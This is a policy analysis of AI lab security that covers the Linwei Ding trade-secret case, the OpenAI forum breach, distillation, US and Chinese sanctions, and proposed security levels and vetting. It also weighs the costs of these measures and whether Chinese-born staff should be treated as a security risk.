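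The companies have little chance to challenge the government's reasoning. Three years before the first case, Rice (2023) warned in *Parties Will Face Barriers Challenging Trade Secret Sanctions* that the law offers few ways to contest a designation and raises serious concerns about due process. MiraclePlus is negotiating with the officials who sanctioned it, so a judge may never hear its denial.

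Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions over some distillation too, although no court has decided when distillation becomes theft of a trade secret. Under this law, the president could decide whether a particular Chinese lab's distillation was theft, and the lab would find it hard to appeal.

### How Beijing responded

China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" the day after the announcement and promised unspecified "necessary measures." It said the country's progress in AI came from long-term research and had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets. But the sanctions don't require the United States to show that theft contributed to that progress. The jury found that Ding stole from Google, which could be true even if the theft contributed nothing to Chinese AI.

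On October 26, a week after the sanctions, the ministry published draft rules for foreigners who infringe Chinese trade secrets. They would let it bar a foreign company from investing or trading in China, stop the company's staff from entering the country, and cancel work and residence permits. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) likens the draft to the American law because it treats trade-secret theft as a matter of national security. The ministry could act before any harm has happened if an infringement poses an "actual threat" to China's sovereignty, security or development interests.

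A foreign company would have only limited procedural protections during the ministry's investigation, according to National Law Review's *China’s Ministry of Commerce Releases Draft Provisions Targeting Foreign Entities* (2026). Steptoe adds that a company could get the penalties eased or lifted by ending the infringement or paying compensation. The public can comment on the draft until November 24.

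The timing makes the draft look like retaliation, but a week is very little time to write such rules. China had also been tightening its control over technology for months:

- In June it extended its trade-secret protections explicitly to data and algorithms.
- In September it gained the power to stop citizens from leaving the country if they break technology-export rules in ways that endanger national security.
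- On October 16, three days before the sanctions, it proposed to prohibit or restrict exports of 40 more technologies, 23 of them in AI.

The ministry was therefore probably already working on the draft, though the sanctions may have affected when it published the document. An American lab that hires engineers from a Chinese competitor could now face the kind of accusation that xAI made against OpenAI, and a ministry would decide the outcome instead of a judge.

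### Policies aimed at the labs

Sanctions and prosecutions do not change a lab's own defenses. The federal government began to take an interest in those defenses before either case was public. In September 2023 Paul Nakasone, who then led the NSA and later joined OpenAI's board, announced an AI Security Center at the agency. In October President Joe Biden issued an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to tell the government how they protected their model weights. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, after both cases had become public. If the cases had been driving policy, the government would more likely have strengthened that requirement than dropped it.

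Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI came closer to the advocates' concerns. It warned that foreign states were almost certainly trying to obtain American AI, and it listed research partnerships, investments, insiders and hacking among the methods such competitors had used. The White House said the memorandum made it a top-tier priority for US intelligence agencies to collect information on competitors' operations against the American AI sector, and that agencies were to give developers timely information about threats. Ding's theft would fit the reference to insiders, but the memorandum does not name him and treats the threat as long-standing.

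In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued an export rule that would have required a license to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. A closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps private. On May 13, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced it was withdrawing the rule, saying it would stifle innovation and damage relations with other countries. The rule would not have stopped Ding, who took documents about hardware, not weights. Thieves don't apply for export licenses, so such a rule works mainly by making legitimate owners more careful about where they keep their models.

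Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that defense, homeland security, commerce and intelligence agencies work with leading AI developers to protect their innovations, but left companies free to decide how much help to accept. It also proposed a center for sharing information about threats to AI security. The plan mentioned malicious hackers and insider threats, but not Ding or OpenAI.

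The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a bill introduced in the House in June 2025, would have the NSA write a playbook for protecting advanced AI from theft. The NSA would have to identify which levels of security would need substantial government involvement, and consider how it might take part in a hypothetical project to build AI inside a highly secure government facility, including how to vet staff and grant clearances. Advocates such as Aschenbrenner had called for a similar project a year earlier. But the bill would only require the NSA to study the idea, and labs would not have to follow the playbook.

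By 2026, distillation had become officials' main concern about AI theft. That September, several agencies issued a joint warning about Chinese companies' use of American models through the models' public services. Better vetting or clearances would not stop this, so the newest concern adds little to the case for government involvement in lab security.

### How far into the labs has the state gone?

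The measures can be ranked by how much control the government takes over a lab's own security.

| What the state does | American examples | Has it happened? | Does it rest on the Ding case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishes thieves and those who profit | Ding's prosecution and the 2026 sanctions | Yes | Yes |
| Advises labs | NSA guidance and the AI Action Plan | Yes | No |
| Shares intelligence with labs | The 2024 memorandum | Ordered, but outsiders cannot see how much labs receive | No |
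| Sets binding security rules | The withdrawn export rule and a California disclosure law | Only in part, and not through a general federal standard | No |
| Places staff in labs or requires clearances | The secure project described in the House bill | No, apart from clearances for government work | No |

The Ding case has therefore most clearly influenced the government actions that interfere least with the labs. Prosecutors needed Google's cooperation, but they did not tell the company how to store its documents or whom to trust with them. Sanctions affect American companies mainly by limiting whom they can do business with.

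The NSA's guidance shows how modest the second level is. In April 2024, its AI Security Center and several partner agencies published advice, mainly for organizations that use AI systems built by others, on running those systems securely, including how to protect model weights. A frontier lab could follow all of it and still fall well short of RAND's top level.

The California law, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they guard unreleased model weights against unauthorized transfer by insiders or outsiders, but it sets no minimum standard. Developers must also report certain serious incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so they would not have to report a spy who copied a model without causing either. They also would not have to report a repeat of Ding's theft or the OpenAI breach, since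 nobody is known to have taken weights in either case.

Some employees of AI companies hold security clearances because they work on classified government projects, and those clearances protect the government's secrets. No American law requires a clearance for everyone who can access a lab's weights. Such a requirement would protect the company's secrets in the same way, but it would also give the government a say in whom a private company can employ.

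The European Union has gone further than the US government on binding rules. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general models to protect the models and the equipment they run on with adequate cybersecurity. Companies can help show that they comply by signing an accompanying code of practice, which commits them to stating which attackers, including insiders, their defenses should stop. They still have a good deal of freedom in interpreting "adequate", which one reader could take to mean RAND's third security level and another its fourth.

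Britain has relied on cooperation. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies, and the government published a voluntary code on AI cybersecurity in January 2025.

The European requirement also did not depend on either American case. The AI Act mentions model theft among the risks that developers should consider, and negotiators reached political agreement on the law in December 2023, three months before Ding's indictment and seven months before the public learned of the breach at OpenAI.

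## Would government-grade security have stopped these thefts, and what would it cost?

Google could have stopped Linwei Ding without government help. Of the protections that only a government can supply, only a security clearance requirement would probably have stopped him, and only because he was not an American citizen. As far as anyone can tell, government help would have made little difference to the 2023 breach at OpenAI. It would have made a modest difference to distillation.

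The table compares six measures with the three incidents. The judgments about OpenAI's forum are the least certain, because nobody has said publicly how the hacker got in.

| Measure | Ding | OpenAI forum | Distillation | Does it need the state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need-to-know access | Would have prevented part of the theft by leaving him fewer documents to copy | Would have missed the break-in but limited what the hacker could read | Would have missed it, since customers see only answers | No |
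| Limits on data leaving company machines | Would probably have prevented or detected the uploads | Unclear, since the hacker may not have used a company machine | Would have missed it, since labs sell the answers | No |
| Reporting of travel and outside jobs | Would probably have missed him, since he lied about his other job | Would have missed an outsider | Would have missed it, since the suspects are customers | No |
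| Security clearances | Would have prevented it by excluding him as a noncitizen | Would have missed an outsider | Would have missed it, for the same reason | Yes |
| Isolated networks | Would have prevented the uploads, but not photographs of a screen | Would have prevented it if the forum was on the isolated network | Would have missed it unless the lab stopped selling the model | Not for the network itself, but probably for SL5 |
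| Government threat briefings | Would probably have missed him, since he dealt with private start-ups | Would probably have missed a lone hacker | Might have helped labs detect it sooner | Yes, though labs can also warn one another |

### What would have caught Ding

Ding's first known upload, of 129 files in one day, was one of the easiest to catch. His way of copying hid the documents' origin from Google's monitoring software, but a rule based on the number of files could have flagged the upload without that information.

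The difficulty with such rules is false alarms. Google's record of uploads and downloads grows by six million events a day, so a rule that wrongly flagged one event in 1,000 would produce 6,000 false alarms daily. A rule that wrongly flagged one in 100,000 would produce 60, which a security team could investigate. These error rates are invented, but a rule as narrow as "more than 100 documents sent to a personal account in one day" might achieve the lower one.

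Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place this kind of monitoring at level 3 of their scale for algorithmic secrets, along with controls on copying text and taking screenshots. Ding's uploads included 4,374 screenshots. At level 4 they add "file tainting," in which the operating system labels a sensitive file and passes the label to anything a program makes from it. If Ding had pasted a labeled document into his notes and turned the notes into a PDF, the PDF would have carried the label, and the computer could have refused to upload it. An employee could still photograph the screen with a phone, as prosecutors say Samaneh Ghandali did.

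Stricter need-to-know access would have left Ding with less to take, though he would still have had the documents his job required. Google did have some restrictions, since Ding was denied access to some of the internal documents he tried to open two days after resigning. But if more than 160,000 people could open many of the 105 documents, as his lawyers claimed, the restrictions were loose on the documents that mattered most.

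The mismatch between Ding's badge and his laptop could have exposed him, but too late to prevent the theft. His intern scanned the badge in December 2023, seven months after the main series of uploads ended. A working alarm on December 4 would still have exposed him 25 days before the outside tip, and given Google's investigator, Bradley Fuller, a good reason to doubt Ding's answers on December 8.

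A duty to report outside work would have depended on Ding's honesty. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the industry, sorts a lab's employees into five tiers by level of access. From the third tier up, employees face limits on second jobs and must report foreign contacts, and from the fourth they must also give notice of travel. Ding would have had plenty to report, including his job at Rongshu and five months in China. According to The Wire China, he also signed an investment agreement on November 20, 2023, giving MiraclePlus 7 percent of his company. But he told Fuller that he had no other job, and he would probably have lied on a form too.

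Checking public sources would have worked better than asking him. The day after his presentation in Beijing, MiraclePlus published a summary that named him and described the computing platform he had supposedly built at Google. Google could have found the summary by searching for it about a month before the tip.

### Would a clearance have helped?

A government clearance investigation goes much deeper than a company's usual check of criminal records and past jobs. Investigators look at finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). They may use a polygraph, and an applicant who lies can face legal consequences as well as lose the job.

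A background investigation when Google hired Ding in 2019 would probably have found nothing, since his first known message to the recruiter in China dates from August 2020. A later one might have found his job at Rongshu, but only if he admitted it or the government had its own information about it. The United States normally grants clearances only to citizens, and Ding was still getting his green card a year after he joined Google, so a clearance requirement would have kept him out because of his citizenship, without anyone finding a sign that he would steal.

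Gekker and colleagues nonetheless cite Ding's conviction for stealing secrets "for the benefit of China" as a reason for deeper government checks. They published their agenda in July 2026, a month before Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of that part of the charges. Their other example supports vetting much better. North Korean operatives have used stolen identities and AI-generated photographs to get technology jobs in the United States, and a thorough identity check could expose them before they start work.

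### A hacker and a paying customer

The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged that even amateurs could exploit leaked passwords, badly configured systems and employees who fall for a trick, so a lone hacker had several possible ways into OpenAI's forum. A rule admitting only company-managed devices would have blocked a hacker who logged in from a private computer with a stolen password, but software monitoring the company's laptops would not have detected the login. If the hacker had taken over an employee's laptop, that software might have raised an alarm, but the rule would not have stopped them.

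An isolated network would have put the forum out of reach either way, as long as employees kept their technical discussions on it. At level 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would confine all work and conversation about the most sensitive methods to approved places. People used to messaging colleagues from home would find this hard, and some would probably move their conversations to a less secure app.

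None of these security measures affects a customer who buys a model's answers. Anthropic's evidence came from its own service, where prompts differed from normal use in volume, structure and focus, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*. Better identity checks on customers would address fraudulent accounts more directly than employee clearances would.

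The most useful outside help against distillation would probably come from other labs. A reseller banned by one lab can open accounts with another, and Gekker and colleagues note that when one organization discovers an attack, others often don't learn of it until it happens again. They suggest a shared center for reporting attacks, like those in finance and energy. Competitors may hesitate to share information for fear of violating antitrust law, and the government could remove that obstacle without seeing any lab's secrets.

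An isolated network could stop outsiders from distilling a model only if the lab never sold it, which would mean giving up those sales. Thiergart and colleagues designed their network mainly for a lab close to automating AI research, whose best model might be worth more used internally than sold to customers.

### Are amateur thefts a fair test?

Supporters of SL5 can reply that these incidents are the wrong test, because they want to protect the weights of future models from the most capable intelligence services, and neither Ding nor the OpenAI hacker is known to have taken any weights. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. The program is meant to give the government and industry the option of top-level protection, which they could not improvise once a state was trying to steal a model.

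This is a strong reply because model weights are large, which makes them easier to defend than ideas, as IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* notes. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the weights in "enclaves" within an already isolated network and physically limiting how fast data can leave, in case every other defense fails.

A hypothetical calculation shows what such a limit would mean:

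1. A lab wants the theft of a two-terabyte model to take at least a year.
2. It must therefore limit outgoing data to about 63 kilobytes per second.
3. If a token takes up about four bytes, the model can send out roughly 16,000 tokens per second.
4. If each user receives 50 tokens per second, the lab can serve about 300 people at once.

The limit might suit a model that only the lab's researchers use, but it would be impractical for a public chatbot with millions of users.

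An advocate who replies that amateur thefts like Ding's are a poor test of SL5 cannot also cite them as evidence that labs need it. Ding's case does support SL3, which a lab has to reach on the way to SL5 because the levels build on one another.

A state could also recruit an employee like Ding. Participants in RAND's workshop on algorithmic secrets considered the most serious threat to be human sources, including employees who reveal secrets in casual conversation.

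### How long would SL5 take, and who has to help?

Gekker and colleagues estimate that labs could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money. They think SL5 would take at least five years and need active support from national security agencies. Three of the twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI labs and could profit if labs followed the paper's advice. RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether that interest had influenced the recommendations.

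Other estimates look more optimistic. Thiergart and colleagues belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), proven technology is already enough to build SL5 sites for running trained models.

These estimates conflict less than they seem to. RAND's sites would run models on fixed software with few outside connections and little physical access, while Gekker and colleagues consider a company whose researchers change its software every day. The task force's date is a goal rather than a prediction. A lab could therefore protect a finished model for a government customer years before it could protect the research for its next one.

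A company can put much of this "government-grade" security in place without the government. Thiergart and colleagues borrow the building rules for rooms in which US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence, including shielding against radio leaks and entrances with two interlocking doors, but let the company's own security chief approve the building. They also adapt the government's clearance questionnaire for private use, relying on records that a company can lawfully obtain.

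Gekker and colleagues nonetheless call private vetting "inherently limited" and leave open whether it is good enough for SL5. A company cannot look up an applicant in classified intelligence files or run a counterintelligence operation against a foreign spy service. As a compromise, they suggest that the government check applicants for links to foreign intelligence without granting a formal clearance. That would give labs the information they most lack and involve the state less than a full clearance system.

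The government could also set a standard for the labs. RAND describes four arrangements:

- The government enforces standards for developers of high-risk models.
- The government approves developers that want to sell to federal agencies.
- An industry group certifies companies that meet its rules.
- Companies regulate themselves, with shared intelligence and technical help from the government.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, has begun work that could support any of these. It has drafted basic security recommendations for AI data centers, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

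Experts at a workshop for *AI Security Priorities* ranked sharing information about threats and incidents second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. They ranked joint investment by governments and labs sixth in importance, but it did not make the top ten for cost-effectiveness. Only 14 people took part, so the exact ranks mean little, but the result is a reason to try cheaper help, such as threat briefings, before building secure sites.

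### Would the state keep the secrets better?

Security clearances do not reliably stop insiders. Jack Teixeira, who maintained computer networks for the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had a Top Secret clearance when he posted classified documents on the chat service Discord in 2022 and 2023. An Air Force investigation found that colleagues had seen him looking at intelligence he did not need for his job but had not fully reported it.

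Harold Martin, a contractor at the NSA, resembles Ding more closely. He took secret material home for about two decades before the FBI arrested him in 2016. Prosecutors estimated that he had about 50 terabytes of data, though not all of it was classified. They never charged him with giving any of it to anyone. Ding copied files for about a year, and Google found them within eight months of his last main upload. In this comparison, Google caught Ding much faster than the NSA caught Martin.

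Both cases suggest that vetting people before giving them access is not enough if nobody restricts or checks what they do once they have it. Two cases are too few to show that the government is worse at keeping secrets than AI companies are. About four million Americans hold clearances or are eligible for them, and very few are known to have leaked secrets. The government also guards against opponents who try much harder than anyone is known to have tried at Google.

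Thiergart and colleagues would require two authorized people for critical operations on model weights, so that even an insider with the highest level of vetting could not copy them alone. Anthropic already requires a second person to approve access to weights, which shows that a company can adopt this part of state practice without state involvement.

### Slower research and fewer hires

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much SL4 or SL5 would slow a frontier lab, but the written requirements show where the delays would come from. Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive coding inside the weight enclaves. A researcher who wanted to change a training run would have to write the code elsewhere, test it and have it cryptographically signed before running it. These steps might reduce the number of small changes a researcher can try in an afternoon from ten to one.

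Researchers could experiment more freely on other parts of the isolated network. But each enclave would have to fit in a single facility, and large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted drives. Labs might have to stop spreading one training run across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues mention that updates could be carried between sites once a day, but call the idea speculative.

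Monitoring tools that work on an office network may be unable to keep up with the data moving through an AI data center, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*. Shutting down machines to contain an intruder also wastes expensive computing time, so a company may hesitate to do it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that securing algorithmic secrets would start to interfere with work at level 3 and would change how the whole organization operates at levels 4 and 5. At level 5, nobody could belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, even though AI researchers often need to combine ideas from different projects. The company would have to follow its security rules even during an outage.

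Some of the experts they consulted who had backgrounds in ordinary cybersecurity doubted the value of shielded and soundproofed rooms, while most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential. The two sides generally didn't dispute that the strictest measures would be expensive. They disagreed mainly about whether a particular lab's secrets were valuable enough to justify the cost.

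Strict rules could also drive away some of a lab's best researchers. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly restrictive personnel security can make an organization less attractive to them, though they don't estimate how many it would lose. Thiergart and colleagues would also restrict employees with the highest access after they leave. Someone with several offers could choose a lab without such rules, so the first lab to adopt them would probably lose the most researchers. Foreign-born employees would have more contacts and travel to report.

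### Less publication and fewer outside checks

At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would have the company review what its researchers publish. The review is meant to keep some research secret, but it could also hold back research that makes AI safer. If a lab invented reinforcement learning from human feedback today, a reviewer who saw its commercial value might well keep it secret, even though it also helps align models with what people want. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which methods labs should share and call the broader question "highly contested."

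Outside researchers would also find it harder to examine the models. By May 2026, every major American frontier lab had agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release, and the center had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). If a lab moved a model to an isolated network, testers who only need to query it could still do so from a terminal inside the secure site.

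The rules would be much harder on researchers who study what happens inside a model, because they need direct access to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues would put this work in the enclaves, where only approved code runs. Visitors without the highest level of vetting would need a fully vetted employee beside them at all times. Government testers who already hold clearances might get through vetting more easily than academics or nonprofit auditors, so tighter security could give the government a larger share of outside oversight.

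Weak security would also undermine safety work. RAND warned in 2024 that whoever steals a model's weights gains a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them." The thief could remove the model's safeguards, and the lab couldn't cut off the thief's access or correct the stolen copy. Even if an auditor showed that the lab's own version refuses to help build a weapon, the stolen copy might still help someone build one.

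A lab that wants both security and outside scrutiny could vet some independent researchers to the same standard as its own staff and let them work inside the secure site. The vetting system proposed by Thiergart and colleagues already assigns outside developers a tier, and a lab could do the same for auditors. The lab would also need to give up any veto over their reports of safety problems, because it could otherwise use a review meant to protect its secrets to hide its failures.

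## Do the cases justify treating Chinese-born staff as a security risk?

A rule admitting only US citizens to sensitive work would have kept Linwei Ding away from Google's documents. It would also have excluded a large share of the people who build American AI, almost none of whom have stolen anything. The known cases justify closer checks on how employees handle secrets, but they are too few to show how much birthplace adds to the risk. The US government has already tried an enforcement program focused on China, and dropped it after little more than three years.

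### The China Initiative

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative on November 1, 2018, to counter national security threats from China, according to Skadden's *DOJ Steps Back From China Initiative* (2022). Its declared target was economic espionage, but *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the department mostly pursued US-based academics of Chinese origin over "research integrity." The most prominent allegation was that a scientist had hidden ties to Chinese institutions when applying for federal grants. A scientist who omits a position at a Chinese university from a grant application may have deceived the funding agency, but has not necessarily stolen a secret.

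The Justice Department openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and brought criminal charges against two dozen. Agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021. His laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. Prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later. The Wire China describes the prosecutions of academics as mostly failures. Thorp, the editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, wrote in *The China Initiative must end* (2022) that the government had found very little evidence, if any, of trade secrets reaching China prematurely.

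Thorp's verdict fits the academic cases better than the corporate ones. Matthew Olsen, then assistant attorney general for national security, said agents of the Chinese government had been caught stealing semiconductor technology and seeds developed for pharmaceutical use. University laboratories publish most of their work and have fewer trade secrets to lose than companies do, so the failure of the grant cases does not show that companies face little danger.

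Olsen ended the initiative on February 23, 2022. In his speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022), he defended the department's motives but conceded that grouping cases under one label had "helped give rise to a harmful perception" that prosecutors applied a lower standard to conduct linked to China or viewed people with Chinese ties differently. He replaced the initiative with a strategy that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea. His division would supervise research cases and weigh the evidence of intent and the link to national or economic security before deciding whether to charge anyone. The department kept pursuing Chinese espionage, and it charged Ding two years later.

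### What the initiative did to scientists

For a 2023 study in PNAS, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022, as the initiative was ending.

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Wanted to contribute to US leadership in science and technology | 89% |
| Did not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
| Worried about collaborating with China | 65% |
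| Had thought about leaving the United States | 61% |
| Wished to avoid applying for federal grants (among those who had received them) | 45% |
| Feared conducting research | 42% |
| Felt unwelcome in the United States | 35% |

These percentages are probably too high for the whole population. No national list of such scientists exists, so the researchers could not draw a random sample, and people who felt threatened had more reason to answer. They also ran the survey on behalf of the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Chen's arrest. Xie and colleagues warn of this bias, though two similar surveys produced largely consistent results.

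The initiative was only one cause of the fear. When asked why they felt unsafe, 67 percent cited government investigations of Chinese-origin researchers and 65 percent cited anti-Asian hate and violence. The link to the investigations is clearest among the 445 respondents who intended to avoid federal grants, 84 percent of whom feared legal liability for mistakes on forms.

*Reverse Brain Drain?*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, measures how many scientists actually left, rather than how many considered it. By tracking Chinese surnames and changes of institution in published papers, it counts 19,955 scientists of Chinese descent who began their careers in the United States and left between 2010 and 2021. It reports that annual departures rose by 75 percent after the initiative began, and that two-thirds of those who left in 2021 went to China. Departures had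 already been rising for years before 2018, while China was investing heavily in science and offering returning researchers attractive jobs. The initiative probably sped up the trend but can't account for all of the increase.

A later study, *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, examines scientists' output after the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, investigated grantees' undisclosed foreign ties. Scientists who had worked with colleagues in China went on to publish less in the life sciences, and their papers had less impact. Two of the 12 scientists interviewed for the study had lost their NIH funding for several years. In 2024 NIH director Monica Bertagnolli acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers, according to *Pandora's Box*.

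All this evidence comes from universities. AI labs pay more and depend far less on federal grants, so their staff may react differently. But a sought-after engineer can change employers more easily than a professor can move a laboratory.

### Was Ding prosecuted because of China?

In April 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the Ding case if it had involved a different country, Law360 reported. At the trial nine months later, prosecutor Casey Boome told the jury, "It is not a crime to want to help China succeed." Boome said the crime was taking and exploiting Google's technology.

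The judge and the prosecutor could both be right, because the government can single out someone who is guilty. Boome was explaining why Ding's conduct was criminal, while Chhabria was wondering how the government chose whom to charge. To get charges dismissed for selective prosecution, a defendant must show that prosecutors spared similar people of another background and chose him for a discriminatory reason. A judge's suspicion is not nearly enough, and Chhabria let the charges go to trial.

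The theft charges look ordinary compared with an earlier case that involved no foreign country. In 2019 prosecutors in the same federal district charged Anthony Levandowski, another former Google engineer, with stealing files about self-driving cars before he left to start a company that Uber bought. He pleaded guilty to one count and was sentenced to 18 months in prison, six months more than Ding, before President Trump pardoned him.

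Chhabria's suspicion is more plausible for the economic-espionage charges, on which he later acquitted Ding. Prosecutors relied partly on Ding's knowledge of China's AI policies, and they might not have built a similar theory around knowledge of French industrial policy. But they may have overreached because the technology was AI and the case was famous, so the weakness of these charges doesn't prove bias.

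### What the law lets a lab do

Under federal and California law, OpenAI cannot refuse to employ people because of their nationality, as a New York Times article reprinted in The Star noted. Federal civil rights law forbids discrimination by national origin, meaning the country a person or their ancestors came from. A separate immigration statute generally stops employers from preferring citizens over refugees and many permanent residents, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. Workers on temporary visas have less protection against a citizens-only rule, but a lab still can't use such a rule as a pretext for excluding Chinese people.

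Security clearances are one exception. If the government requires a clearance for a job, the employer can turn away someone who can't get one.

Export controls can require AI labs to treat Chinese nationals differently from some other foreign staff. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that nationals of partner countries can sometimes see such technology without a license, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. For military technology, the government's policy is to refuse licenses for Chinese nationals. These rules can affect an AI lab that makes no weapons, because a model may produce controlled information when staff test whether it could help someone build a weapon. A lab might therefore have to exclude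 Chinese nationals from some of these tests, but not from working with its models in general.

Deemed-export rules depend on immigration status, not birthplace. An engineer born in Shanghai who has become an American citizen or permanent resident is not a "foreign person" under them. Ding was close to getting his green card almost two years before his first known upload, so the rules would probably not have stopped him.

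The government can restrict access by nationality much further than a lab may on its own. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person, anywhere, access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The restriction applied to all foreign nationals, not only Chinese ones, until the department lifted it on June 30. Just Security reports that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models, but industry objections kept the idea out of a June executive order.

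California law also complicates discreet background checks. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate must explain the inquiry, get written permission and let the candidate request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organization that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because employers don't want to give a suspected spy the counterintelligence file. Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation. That would protect the file, but an innocent candidate could lose a job because of a mistake they never get to see.

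### How many people would a ban exclude?

Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, argued in 2024 for accepting some risk. "We need the best and brightest minds working on this technology," he told the Times, adding that the company had to work out how to handle the risks that came with them.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to Just Security. Researchers from China made up 38 percent of the top AI researchers working in the United States and Americans 37 percent, up from 27 and 31 percent three years earlier, according to MacroPolo think tank figures in Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*.

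Antena 3 also writes that nearly 40 percent of the labs' employees are Chinese, but the figures don't show this because they cover leading researchers, not the engineers, salespeople and managers who make up much of a company. MacroPolo also counts people by where they took their first degree, so its figures only roughly match birthplace or citizenship. The labs don't publish their own figures.

The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers in the United States and found that 87 were still there six years later, according to the Ukrainian outlet 24tv. Beijing seems to regard their departure from China as a loss. It has begun requiring some AI specialists at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get permission before traveling abroad. It says the rule is meant to slow the flow of engineers to the United States, which an American ban on Chinese staff would help it do.

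### Are some employees easier to coerce?

The best argument for treating Chinese citizens differently is that the Chinese state could coerce even those who are loyal. China's National Intelligence Law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and the state can put pressure on relatives who still live in China. In January 2026, eleven US senators asked the energy secretary to ban Chinese citizens from America's national laboratories on these grounds. New Kerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026) reports that they argued vetting was not enough. A background check can establish that someone is honest today, but not what they would do if officials put pressure on their family.

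Such pressure does happen. In Operation Fox Hunt, a campaign to force certain Chinese nationals to return home, operatives allegedly threatened one man's daughter over social media. They also brought his elderly father to the United States to warn him that his family would suffer if he stayed. Olsen cited the case in the same speech where he ended the China Initiative.

But the known thefts of AI secrets don't support the coercion argument. Nothing reported from Ding's trial suggests that anyone threatened him. Prosecutors say a Saudi royal offered a place in an AI project to Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI. That would be an inducement, not a threat, and a ban on Chinese citizens would not have applied to him.

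Birthplace is also a crude measure of exposure to coercion. An engineer who left China as a child with her whole family may have nobody there for the state to threaten, while her American-born colleague may have a wife whose parents live in Beijing. A lab worried about coercion needs to know about such ties and needs employees to report threats, but employees who expect to become suspects have good reason to keep quiet. Olsen similarly warned that losing the trust of the communities Beijing targets could harm national security.

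Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, said in October 2026 that he was "90% sure" China already had spies at OpenAI and Anthropic. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports that he wants mandatory background checks and perhaps hiring limits like those in aerospace. His opinion deserves some weight because he had worked at both companies, but neither NDTV nor Antena 3 reports any evidence he gave for the figure. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible.

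### A few thieves among thousands of employees

Coxon could be right about the spies but wrong about hiring limits. Ten spies among several thousand Chinese-born employees would be a serious problem for a lab, but almost all of those employees would be innocent.

Invented figures make the trade-off clearer. Suppose 20,000 people at American labs can reach valuable secrets, and 5,000 of them were born in China. Suppose also that one in 1,000 of the Chinese-born staff is a thief, compared with one in 5,000 of the others. This fivefold difference is an assumption that favors supporters of a ban. There would then be five thieves among the Chinese-born staff and three among the others.

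| Policy | Thieves it catches | Effect on honest staff |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude everyone born in China | 5 of 8 | 4,995 people lose access |
| Investigate suspicious conduct, using checks that flag half of all thieves and 1 percent of honest staff | 4 of 8 | About 200 people face questions |

The ban excludes one more thief, along with almost 5,000 honest people. An intelligence service that could no longer use Chinese-born employees would try to recruit others, and money can tempt people of any nationality. Peter Williams, who sold hacking tools to a Russian broker, was a manager at an American defense contractor. Spies' ability to adapt weakens the argument a supporter could make, that the ban is worthwhile if a single theft could endanger the country.

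Nobody knows how often Chinese-born staff or their colleagues steal AI secrets. Ding's is the only reported conviction, and one conviction cannot show whether Chinese-born staff steal more often than others. Even a longer list of convictions might mislead, because investigators who watch one group more closely will find more cases in it. The true rates could be much higher if spies have gone undetected, but that would also strengthen the case for monitoring everyone with access.

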